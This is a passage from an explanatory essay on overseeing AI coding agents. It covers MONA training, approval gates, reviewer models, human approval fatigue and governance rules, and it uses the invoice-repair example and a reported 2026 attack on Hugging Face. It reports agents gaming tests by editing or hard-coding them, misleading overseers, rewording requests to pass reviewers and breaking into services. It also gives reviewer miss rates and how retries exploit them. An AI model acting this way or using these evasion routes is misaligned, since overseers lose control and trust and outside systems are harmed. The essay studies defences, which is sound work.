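MONA can't prevent a hack that takes a single step. In the programming task, a model could still hard-code the answers to the expected tests, which Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't protect against. A planner could also falsely describe an edit to the tests as an update to last year's tax rate. If the overseer believes it, training reinforces the edit, so a planner can still learn to fool its overseer. Letting the agent explain its actions helps an honest planner, but also makes it easier to mislead the overseer.

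Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough for the overseer to judge reliably. This makes hacks within a single step easier to detect, though a capable enough system might still do a lot of harm in a very short step.

The agent also won't learn a good plan if the overseer can't see why it is good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have rated the move badly, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. In the invoice project, rewriting one obscure function first might make ten later repairs easy, but the planner would get no credit for this unless the overseer foresaw the benefit.

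However, the agent can do more than copy its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for each possible action accurately reflects how well an expert would do after that action, the agent will do at least as well as the expert. In practice, its advantage over the expert depends on how accurate the approval is.

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the models of the time, because those models could do only limited harm and monitoring was an easier remedy. The *MiMo-V2.6* team's checks during training are one example of this monitoring. The case for waiting to use MONA looks weaker since agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Farquhar's group also warned that training against a monitor can teach an agent to evade it, as had already happened with the tampering detector in 2020.

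MONA changes only what training reinforces, so a planner trained this way can still receive the results of each test run while it works and revise its plan until a version passes.

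## Approval of actions, and rules on who may give it

In MONA and decoupled approval, an overseer's rating changes what a model learns but can't stop the agent from acting. An approval gate holds an action until someone permits it, without changing the model's weights. In the invoice project, a gate could hold the edit to the three tests until a reviewer approved it, so the agent would lack the authority to make that edit alone. How much this helps depends on who the reviewer is and how closely they look.

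### A rule from bookkeeping

Companies practised separation of duties long before they had computers. One clerk orders goods, another records the delivery and a third releases the payment. A clerk who wants to pay for goods that never arrived therefore needs an accomplice.

In April 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney brought this practice into computer security. Their paper, as summarised in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, said that earlier work had concentrated on secrecy, which the defence establishment wanted, and had neglected integrity, which businesses needed. A bank, for example, has more to fear from someone altering a balance than from someone reading it.

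Clark and Wilson based their policy on separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail. A well-formed transaction changes important data only through an approved procedure that keeps the data consistent, much as double-entry bookkeeping records every payment in two accounts. The audit trail lets someone reconstruct who did what. For the invoice project, this could mean that changes enter the program only through a procedure that runs the master copy of the tests, that someone other than the agent approves any change to those tests, and that the agent can't edit the log.

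Separation of duties can apply to each transaction instead of each job title. A clerk may prepare payment vouchers and sign cheques, but may never sign the cheque for a voucher they prepared. Similarly, an agent could review other agents' edits but not its own.

Requiring a second person to approve an action works because accomplices are hard to find. A clerk who suggests a fraud to a colleague risks exposure. A model that suggests one to another copy of itself runs no such risk, so the copy's approval is a rather weak substitute for a second person's.

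### One action through the gate

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a gate in its coding agent, where a model replaces the person who would otherwise approve each action. Suppose the agent in the invoice project has corrected the rounding and is about to publish the change directly to the main version of the program, which the whole company shares.

1. The model requests a tool call that contains the exact command. Nothing has happened yet.
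2. The harness compares the request with fixed permissions. It lets the agent read and search files without further review, and also edit files inside the project. It suspends any rule of the user's that is broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise skip the review.
3. Everything else goes to a reviewing model, which first gives a bare yes or no. Its instructions tell it to block if in doubt.
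4. If the quick answer is to block, the reviewer considers the same request again, this time with written reasoning. It works out what the command would really do, checks this against more than twenty kinds of forbidden action, and asks whether the user authorised it. Publishing straight to the main version is on the list, so the reviewer refuses unless the developer asked for it.
5. The harness runs an approved action. If the reviewer refuses, the harness gives the agent the reason and tells it to look for a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, it turns to a person, or ends the run if there is nobody to ask.
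6. A complete gate also records the request, the verdict and the result somewhere the agent can't alter them.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the reviewer, which is sensible because planners can learn to write persuasive plans. It removes the tool output because an attacker may have planted instructions there.

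This leaves the reviewer without some facts. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job or made it up. Still, the reviewer caught fewer unauthorised actions when Anthropic let it read everything. It caught the most when it saw only the tool calls, but it then also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

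When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent receives the instruction as if it came from a user, so every action that follows looks authorised. Anthropic's gate therefore reviews the instruction when the work is delegated, while it is still clear that an agent chose it. The gate also reviews the second agent's actions before the results go back to the first.

### Which actions need a gate?

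Designers usually sort actions by how easily someone could undo them and how far their effects reach. The table sorts the invoice project's actions this way.

| | Effects stay inside the project | Effects reach other people or systems |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to undo** | Editing the tax file: no gate | Changing a setting on a shared server: review by a model |
| **Hard to undo** | Deleting the only copy of a log: review by a model | Emailing corrected invoices to customers: approval by a person |

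A rule that required approval only for irreversible actions would rarely apply. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But the study looked at each call in isolation, and harm can build up over several calls. For example, an agent could split a forbidden refund into smaller ones, none of which looks serious.

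This way of sorting actions works much better for accidents such as the PocketOS deletion than for reward hacking. An edit to three tests is small, stays inside the project and is easy to undo, so under auto mode's standard rules the agent can make it without review. The same goes for reading a leaked solution. Anthropic allows project edits without review because developers can inspect them later in the version history. That is a fair reason if somebody does inspect them. But the pass count rises as soon as the tests change, and if the run is part of training, restoring the files doesn't undo what the model has already learned from the reward.

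A gate against reward hacking therefore has to check whether an action touches the evaluator or the data it uses, however trivial the action looks. The developer could send every edit in the test folder to a reviewer. To catch hard-coded totals as well, the reviewer would have to read every change to the source code and recognise a cheat. Zhong and colleagues found that models often failed to recognise cheats in large projects.

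### Models as reviewers

Anthropic measured its gate on ordinary work and on dangerous actions.

| Test | Quick review only | Quick and careful review |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's staff: harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions: actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out: actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

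The careful review makes the gate tolerable for users but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is the most relevant to real agents but also the least certain. It is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but mistakenly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, it might take a request to clean up some proposed changes as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but every fix did more harm than good.

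Retries make a reviewer's mistakes more serious. If a reviewer misses 17% of dangerous actions and each attempt is independent, an agent that tries three times gets one through 43% of the time. With 20 attempts, it almost certainly succeeds. But an attack that needs three different dangerous steps succeeds only 0.5% of the time if the agent gets one attempt at each step, and 8% of the time if it gets three.

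Real attempts aren't independent, since a reviewer will probably refuse the same request twice but may accept a reworded one. The limit on refusals is therefore important, because it restricts the agent's search for a request that the reviewer will accept. This weakens the second premise, that something searches for high scores. A per-session limit would do less against hundreds of agents that share what they learn, as OpenAI's did in July.

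OpenAI has a similar reviewer, called auto-review, in its coding agent Codex. When a tool call needs more than the usual permissions, another model reviews it first, then blocks it or asks the user. OpenAI ran auto-review on records of some of the runs involved in the attack on Hugging Face, and it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. OpenAI also found that using the harness and instructions from its products could cut attacks on outside infrastructure to less than 1% of the rate without them.

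These results are encouraging, but they come from preliminary tests that OpenAI ran on its own safeguards when it already knew what its agents had done. OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs or the exact share of actions flagged, and its technical report names the harness as ChatGPT's in one passage and Codex's in another. The "less than 1%" figure is relative to a baseline that OpenAI doesn't state. If agents compromised something in 500 of 10,000 runs without the safeguards, they might still do so in up to five with them.

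A replay also can't show what the agents would have done after a refusal. They might have given up, as some did when they saw the attack on the message board, or tried to work out what the reviewer would accept, as they did with the evaluator.

### People as reviewers

Users accept nearly all of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic put the rate at 93% in its description of auto mode, and at 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also accept 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

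Anthropic tested people's attention to permission requests more directly by hiring 1,053 people for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 people (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

People also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is approval fatigue, in which people who get many requests stop reading them. Gomes and McPeak of Cursor, which makes a competing coding agent, give the same problem as a reason for their own automated reviewer.

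The participants worked in a test environment, where a bad command couldn't damage anything of theirs, so they might read more carefully on their own projects. Anthropic also designed the study and used it to justify a change to its own product. Even so, the difference between 13.6% and 89% is so large that much of it would probably remain after correcting for these problems.

Adding a human reviewer after auto mode would have helped very little. Auto mode let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the participants refused only six of those, which would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the model's, people would have caught about 16 of the 116. Apparently the commands that the model missed were also harder for people to spot.

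Anthropic also reports that serious unintended harm occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This is much weaker evidence, because all of these sessions came from a set that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, and another model judged the harm. Users had also chosen the mode themselves, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

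Users often get rid of permission requests altogether. In June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. For 5% the rule allowed any command, and for another 43% it allowed tools that can run almost any code, which is nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. Each of these choices lets the agent do things it could otherwise only propose. An agent may end up with very wide authority because its user got tired of clicking, even though no one decided it needed that much.

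Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. Some of these rejections must be matters of taste, so they don't measure how many dangerous plans people catch, and Balepur and colleagues found that people are poor judges of which plans will work. But users evidently stop to think about plans, which suggests that a reviewer's limited attention is better used there than on each of a long series of commands.

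Experienced users approve less and interrupt more. In Anthropic's February study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals about 20% of the time, and people with around 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. The share of turns (stretches of work from when the agent starts until it stops) that users interrupted also rose with experience, from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

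The Decoder was more skeptical, pointing out that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The reasons for interrupting also suggest that users were mostly trying to get the job done rather than guarding against dangerous actions. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

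Human involvement also appears to decline as tasks get harder. In the data on customers' agents, people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. A person can interrupt an agent only if they are watching and the action is slow enough to stop, but PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds.

### Who may stop a run?

When a company trains or tests its own agents, there may be no user to ask. OpenAI's on-call staff saw the alert on 27 June and let the run continue. The company has since changed the rule and the default. Its monitors examine an agent's tool calls and written reasoning, and OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm,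 they are expected to pause the activity.

Responders now need a reason to let the run continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it. This is probably the most valuable part of the change. But the rule doesn't require approval for any particular action, so the agents keep acting while the monitors and staff work out what is happening.

A response within an hour would have been quick enough to interrupt an attack that took days, but individual steps can happen much faster. According to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report, on 11 July agents posted Hugging Face's production credentials to their message board 26 minutes after first obtaining such data. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page, and describes fully automatic shutdown for severe cases as its eventual goal.

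OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires the monitoring for all internal reinforcement learning and testing with tools on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for every use of the stronger Astra models with tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

How well the monitors work depends largely on what they can learn from a model's reasoning. Research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that written reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's motives (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki replied that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions. The agents in the July case were quite open in their reasoning, so it doesn't show how well the monitors would work on a model that wasn't.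 The monitors also examine actions, which are harder to disguise.

OpenAI has said less about who makes the final decisions. Its August report lists decisions that need clear owners, including pausing a run, isolating systems, notifying affected companies and approving a restart, but it doesn't assign them to particular roles. The research team is among those paged, as it should be, because it knows the experiment best. But it may have weeks of work that depend on the run, so under separation of duties someone else would have to approve the restart.

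OpenAI's new security requirements bar high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, even through another service. If a task needs web content, they can use only a store of saved content. Two separate layers of network controls enforce this, so that a single flaw shouldn't let an agent out. Unlike the pause rule, these limits apply before an agent acts and don't depend on anyone recognising what it is doing.

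### Investigators, auditors and lawmakers

Companies wrote most of these rules for themselves. After the July attack, Fortune (2026) observed that most governments had so far declined to require safeguards inside AI companies. The table compares OpenAI's rules with the main outside proposals and rules.

| Rule or proposal | What it does | Does it cover training and internal tests? |
|---|---|---|
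| OpenAI's isolation requirements | Limit authority | Yes |
| OpenAI's pause rule | Stops a run after an alert, without prior approval of actions | Yes, and all tool use by Astra models |
| METR's proposal | Calls for records and independent investigation | Yes |
| White House Accord | Commits companies to internal controls, audits and board review | The published dates don't specify this |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Requires that people can override or stop a high-risk system | No |
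| Singapore's agentic AI framework | Advises limits on authority and human approval | Mainly covers agents in use |

METR wants companies to log incidents in which agents act against their users' intentions, and to investigate the worst ones in depth. It had already documented 44 such incidents in May 2026, using information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly. The investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for earlier signs of the behaviour.

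METR's proposal applies separation of duties to the inquiry, so that the company whose agents misbehaved doesn't also determine why they did. METR and Redwood Research had only part of the proposed access when they investigated the July attack. The proposal wouldn't limit any agent's authority, but it could reveal which limits had failed.

The American government has chosen voluntary commitments. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, report that six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, with "super intelligence" serving as the administration's name for AI in general. The Accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have now accepted:

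- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

According to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That wording fits the July attack fairly well and isn't limited to released products. But each company sets its own standards and hires its own auditor, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor could be in place on December 31 without having examined any training runs.

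The EU AI Act is binding but covers a different set of cases. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and stay alert to automation bias. This bias is the tendency to trust a machine too readily, and is closely related to approval fatigue.

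Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The closest it comes is a rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, which normally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. An agent that repairs invoice software would usually fall outside the high-risk category. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, so Article 14 wouldn't have applied to OpenAI's tests in July. The duty was originally due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

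Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from January 2026, deals with approval gates more directly, but it is voluntary. It advises organisations to give an agent only the tools and data its task requires, and to choose checkpoints where a person must approve the agent's actions, particularly irreversible ones. It also recommends checking over time whether human oversight still works. A company could do this by occasionally adding a dangerous request to the real ones, as Anthropic did in its study, and counting how many people refuse it.

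## What the controls cost in adaptive capability

Approving one plan takes less time than approving hundreds of actions, but a plan written at the start can't take account of what the agent finds out later. Any control that hides results from an agent, or makes it wait for them, also makes it somewhat less able to adapt. This affects safety too, because people switch off controls that get in their way, as many users of Claude Code have done with permission requests.

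### Finding out by running

Suppose one of the three failing invoice tests passes when the agent runs it alone and fails only when it runs after another test, because the other test switches the program to last year's tax rate and never switches it back. Nothing in the tax file looks wrong. An agent could perhaps find the cause by reading every file, but it would probably find it much faster by running the tests in a different order and printing the tax rate each time.

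A planner that had read only the tax file might plan to change the rounding, run the tests and report the result. The executor would then change a line that wasn't causing the failure, and the test would still fail. A more careful planner would include a step that prints the tax rate, but the right next step depends on the rate. The planner could write instructions for every possible result, but with two possible results at each of ten points, there would be 1,024 routes through the plan.

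Long jobs are hard to plan in advance even if each step is fairly predictable. If a job has 20 steps, and each has an independent 10% chance of contradicting the plan, the chance that the plan survives to the end is

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12.$$

If each step had a 1% chance of invalidating the plan, the plan would remain valid to the end 82% of the time. A fixed plan is therefore reasonable for routine work, such as sending monthly invoices, but poor for debugging.

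Replanning recovers most of the loss. Suppose the planner can revise the plan after each contradiction, and nine revisions out of ten work. Only 1% of steps then end the job, so the chance of finishing rises from 12% to 82%, and each job needs about two revisions. But the planner has to see the results to revise the plan, which restores the feedback that the fixed plan had removed. If an honest repair fails, the planner can try hard-coding the totals, and if that fails too, it can try editing the tests.

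### Fixed and changing plans compared

Some experiments clearly show the expected loss. *AEROS* (2026) describes a robot task in which an alignment step failed at random 30% of the time. A fixed plan succeeded in 70% of 100 trials, and replanning after every step succeeded in all of them. The failure rate alone would produce the 70% result, so the trial mostly confirms that a fixed plan can't recover from a fault it doesn't provide for. Replanning took 0.7 extra steps on average and five calls to the planner instead of one.

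In *Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs through Structural Context Modeling* (2026), an agent with a fixed plan almost never succeeded when its surroundings were uncertain or its actions had irreversible side effects. Its one advantage over more adaptive agents was that it stopped sooner once its plan had become unworkable.

The results are more mixed for agents that use websites. In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026) chose 158 tasks that agents without an explicit plan had failed in all 25 attempts. They gave agents either a fixed list of steps or a list they rewrote before every action, and ran each task five times.

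| Model | Solved at least once, list rewritten | Solved at least once, list fixed | Average success, list rewritten | Average success, list fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.1% | 5.1% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL | 5.1% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.5% | 5.7% | 3.7% | 3.0% |

Rewriting the list helped two of the three models solve more tasks, but their successes were less repeatable. The agents that kept replanning often looped, lost track of their progress or marked steps as complete too early. The plan's wording mattered at least as much. With a fixed plan written as a short narrative, Gemini's average success was 5.5%. All these differences are small, since 3.7% and 3.0% of 790 runs are about 29 and 24 successes.

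The executor in this study also saw every page and chose every click, so the fixed plan served more as advice than as a restriction. An agent that could do only what its plan specified would presumably lose more adaptive capability.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, recommends planning first for well-defined tasks and alternating between planning and acting for exploratory ones. It also describes a hybrid in which the agent follows a fixed outline but improvises within each step. The hybrid would suit the invoice project, although the agent could also use its freedom within each step to cheat.

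### Plans written before reading any outside data

Research on prompt injection has measured more directly how much adaptive capability an agent loses when it is bound to a plan. In CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, one model writes a complete program after seeing only the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. A second model reads outside data but can't call tools. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from.

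Suppose the developer asks such a system to look up this year's tax rate and add it to the invoice program. The first model writes a program that fetches the government's web page, uses the second model to extract the rate from it, and saves the result. An instruction planted on the page could make the second model return the wrong rate, but it couldn't add a step that uploads the project's passwords.

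Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL on 112 professional tasks in which one agent delegated work to four others. When every agent used CaMeL, the success rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The drop averaged 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so it may shrink as models improve. On a separate benchmark, CaMeL cut the share of prompt injections that succeeded from 12.9% to 0.2%.

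Most of the failures came from committing to a plan before seeing any data. Sometimes the result an agent fetched showed that the job needed another action, but the program had no step for it. In other cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead. The program continued anyway, because the model that wrote it never received the reply.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen probably lose more adaptability to these controls, because so much can appear there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a planner wrote the whole program without seeing the screen, including fallbacks for surprises such as a cookie notice. The average program had 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for tasks with well-defined tools. Roughly half of each plan was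 fallbacks that a given run never used. But the system solved 58% of 60 tasks within three attempts, compared with only 18% without the instructions and checks that produced these fallbacks.

Foerster and colleagues report keeping up to 57% of a leading model's performance. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without protection, the protected version solved 57% in at least one of five attempts and 28% on a single attempt. The unprotected model probably solved some of those tasks by luck, so the single-attempt figure exaggerates the loss, but a user who has to pick the successful attempt out of five won't get the full 57%.

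Another variant calls the planner again before each action but still hides from it what the second model read. It used 29.6 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as an unprotected agent, while the single plan used 1.88 times as many. On the 60 tasks, it solved 33% on the first attempt and 67% within five, compared with 42% and 65% for the single plan. Replanning evidently helps little if the planner can't see what happened.

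How much capability an agent loses by following a fixed plan depends largely on its job. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) reasoned through the losses in ten applications but didn't measure them. They expect an email assistant to lose very little, because the right sequence of actions rarely depends on what the emails contain. An agent that queries a database loses more, because it can no longer use the results to decide whether it needs another query. For a coding agent, the safest of their designs reduces outside code to a formal list of functions, without explanations or examples. In the invoice project, the agent would learn that a tax function returns a number, but might miss a comment warning that it always rounds down.

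All these designs target prompt injection, so the figures measure how much capability separation removes, not how it affects reward hacking. A planner that had learned to cheat could write the cheat into its program from the start, for example as a fallback that replaces the expected totals if the tests still fail.

### Will people settle for tools?

The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people won't accept such limits for long. In this argument, a tool only gives information, and people approve and carry out every action, while an agent acts for itself. The main steps are:

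1. Users want results. A driver wants to arrive, and directions are only a means to that.
2. A person in the loop becomes the slowest step. If human checks take up half the time needed for each decision, faster software can at most double the speed.
3. An agent can do whatever a tool can, because it can choose not to act. With enough training, it should therefore perform at least as well.
4. Choosing actions also makes a system more intelligent, because it can select its own data and experiments. AlphaGo began by learning to predict human moves and became superhuman by playing against itself.
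5. Some people will choose agents, and competition will push others to follow.

The spread of coding agents supports the first two steps and the last. The third is true in principle but can fail in practice, as *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) shows with planning puzzles. The paper proves that an agent acting step by step can always match one that plans everything first if it has enough steps, because it can read the task, work out a full plan and then carry it out.

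The tested models did much worse when they acted than when they planned in advance. The best combination of model and method solved 78% of the solvable puzzles by planning, but at most 40% by acting. The acting agents changed things far more often than they checked the current state, and a single illegal move ended the run. The comparison puts acting at a disadvantage, because the task description already contained everything an agent needed to know, and the models were not the strongest available. Still, the results show that an agent with more options than a tool can use them badly.

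Gwern's fourth step relies on a very broad meaning of "action", which includes choosing which part of an input to process or which example to study next. A model can make such choices without permission to change any files, and AlphaGo needed only a simulated board. The step is a good argument for letting systems search and experiment, but a much weaker one for giving them wide authority.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes an alternative in which general ability comes from many separate services. The discussion site LessWrong defines a service, in Drexler's sense, as something that delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in bounded time. Developing new services can itself be a service, so the technology could improve quickly without a single agent pursuing open-ended goals. Drexler regards agents as one kind of product, not as what drives progress. He also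 argues that people can guide and monitor AI research from outside its fastest loop, so oversight need not slow it down.

In the invoice project, the two positions are closer than they seem. A coding agent with a copy of the project, three tests to fix and an hour to do it is roughly a service in Drexler's sense, even though it runs a loop. It can still discover the problem with the order of the tests. The disagreement matters more for jobs that involve many systems and have no obvious end, where strict bounds would exclude much of the work. Bounds also don't prevent reward hacking, since the service could hard-code the totals within its hour.

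### Approving a 27-hour task

Gwern's point about the slowest step matters more as tasks get longer. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is how long people typically take to finish tasks that a model completes half the time. In a November 2026 post on models' ability to do AI research, METR estimated that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

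Suppose an agent needs one approval for every five minutes that the work would take a skilled person. A 27-hour task then needs 324 approvals, which take 5.4 hours at one minute each. An agent that could otherwise finish in two hours now takes 7.4 hours, and a model ten times as fast would save only 1.8 hours. The agent also has to wait for someone to be available for each approval.

The reviewer's attention is unlikely to last. In Anthropic's study, people refused only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 or more requests, and this reviewer would reach 50 less than a sixth of the way through the job. A model can review faster and doesn't get tired, but small error rates add up. If it wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, as Anthropic's gate did, a job with 324 reviews has a 73% chance of at least one mistaken refusal. An agent that can revise its plan may find another way to do the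 step, but an agent following a fixed plan would stop there.

Reviewing larger pieces of work is usually more practical. The developer could let the agent experiment freely and then read the finished change once, along with the test results. But this works only if nothing the agent does before the review can cause serious harm.

### Persistence as an asset and a hazard

An agent that gave up after its first failed repair would never find out about the order of the tests. OpenAI says that the ability to work persistently for long periods is crucial for complex tasks, and that its models rarely gave up on any task in ExploitGym, the security benchmark they were taking in July. It also found that they often turned to forbidden methods as they kept going. In May, the agent with the impossible spreadsheet task kept working and eventually tried to break into an internal service to reach the internet.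 The attempt failed, but it came from the same persistence that users pay for. OpenAI also can't simply train agents to avoid shortcuts, because users often want agents to take them.

A calculation with invented numbers can illustrate when persistence is most dangerous. Suppose 10% of jobs are impossible. On the rest, each attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding honestly. On any job, each attempt also has a 1% chance of succeeding by cheating, and the agent stops at its first success.

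| Failed attempts so far | Chance that the job is impossible | Chance that a success on the next attempt is a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 24% | 12% |
| 30 | 73% | 27% |
| 50 | 96% | 70% |

The first ten attempts are well worth making. After 50 failures, the job is almost certainly impossible, and most later successes would be cheats, even if the agent is no more inclined to cheat than it was at the start. If agents also become more willing to break rules over time, as OpenAI found, this happens sooner. Developers therefore have more reason to suspect a success that follows many failures, although some of these successes will be real solutions to the hard problems the agent was bought to solve.

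### Keeping the freedom to change course

Several arrangements let an agent respond to what it finds while limiting what it can do.

| Arrangement | What the agent can still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Free action in an isolated copy | Run anything, break things and try again | The copy may lack something the job needs |
| Reversible actions by default | Work on the real system and correct its mistakes | Nobody can take back a sent email |
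| Replanning within fixed permissions | Choose each step in the light of the last | The search for a high score continues |
| An honourable way to give up | Stop and explain the problem | The agent may not recognise when to stop |

An isolated copy is probably the best fit for the invoice project. The agent can run the tests in any order and even rewrite its own copies of them, but it can't reach the master copies. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that isolating the part of a database agent that runs code doesn't make the agent less useful, but that restricting a coding agent to trusted documentation makes it much less useful. The copy must also be fully isolated. OpenAI's agents had separate sandboxes in July, but all of them could reach the same software service.

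Some work has to happen on the real system, and there it helps to make actions reversible. A database could keep deleted records for a week, which would have made the PocketOS deletion much less serious. Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, list reversibility among the objectives an agent should weigh, and warn that an agent trained only for efficiency may ignore it. They propose this as a principle and don't test it. Making actions reversible, like approval gates based on reversibility, protects mainly against accidents.

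*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes a system that replans within fixed permissions. The planner chooses actions one at a time, but software masks the parts of the screen that contain untrusted content and prevents the planner from typing into them. When the software blocks an action, it returns a standard reason that never quotes the hidden content. The planner can then try something else, but can't change the rules. This makes the system much more adaptable than a fixed program. However, it prevents reward hacking only as well as the permissions do, because the planner can keep trying everything they allow.

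Giving the agent an acceptable way to stop addresses the pressure to complete the task. Zhou and colleagues argue that asking a question, passing a decision to a person and declining to act should all count as proper actions, equal to completing the task. In the ImpossibleBench experiments, OpenAI's models cheated far less on contradictory tests when they could flag the task for a human.

Giving agents the option to declare a task impossible isn't always enough. The agents that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested could declare a puzzle unsolvable, but they recognised fewer than 10% of the unsolvable ones. They almost never gave up on a solvable puzzle, so they erred heavily towards carrying on. An agent can find a contradiction between a test and its description by reading them, but these agents had to work out that no plan could succeed, which is much harder. A developer can avoid relying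 on that judgement by limiting the number of attempts and having the agent report back when it reaches the limit. The agent then has to explain only what it tried and what happened, and the developer can decide whether to allow more attempts.
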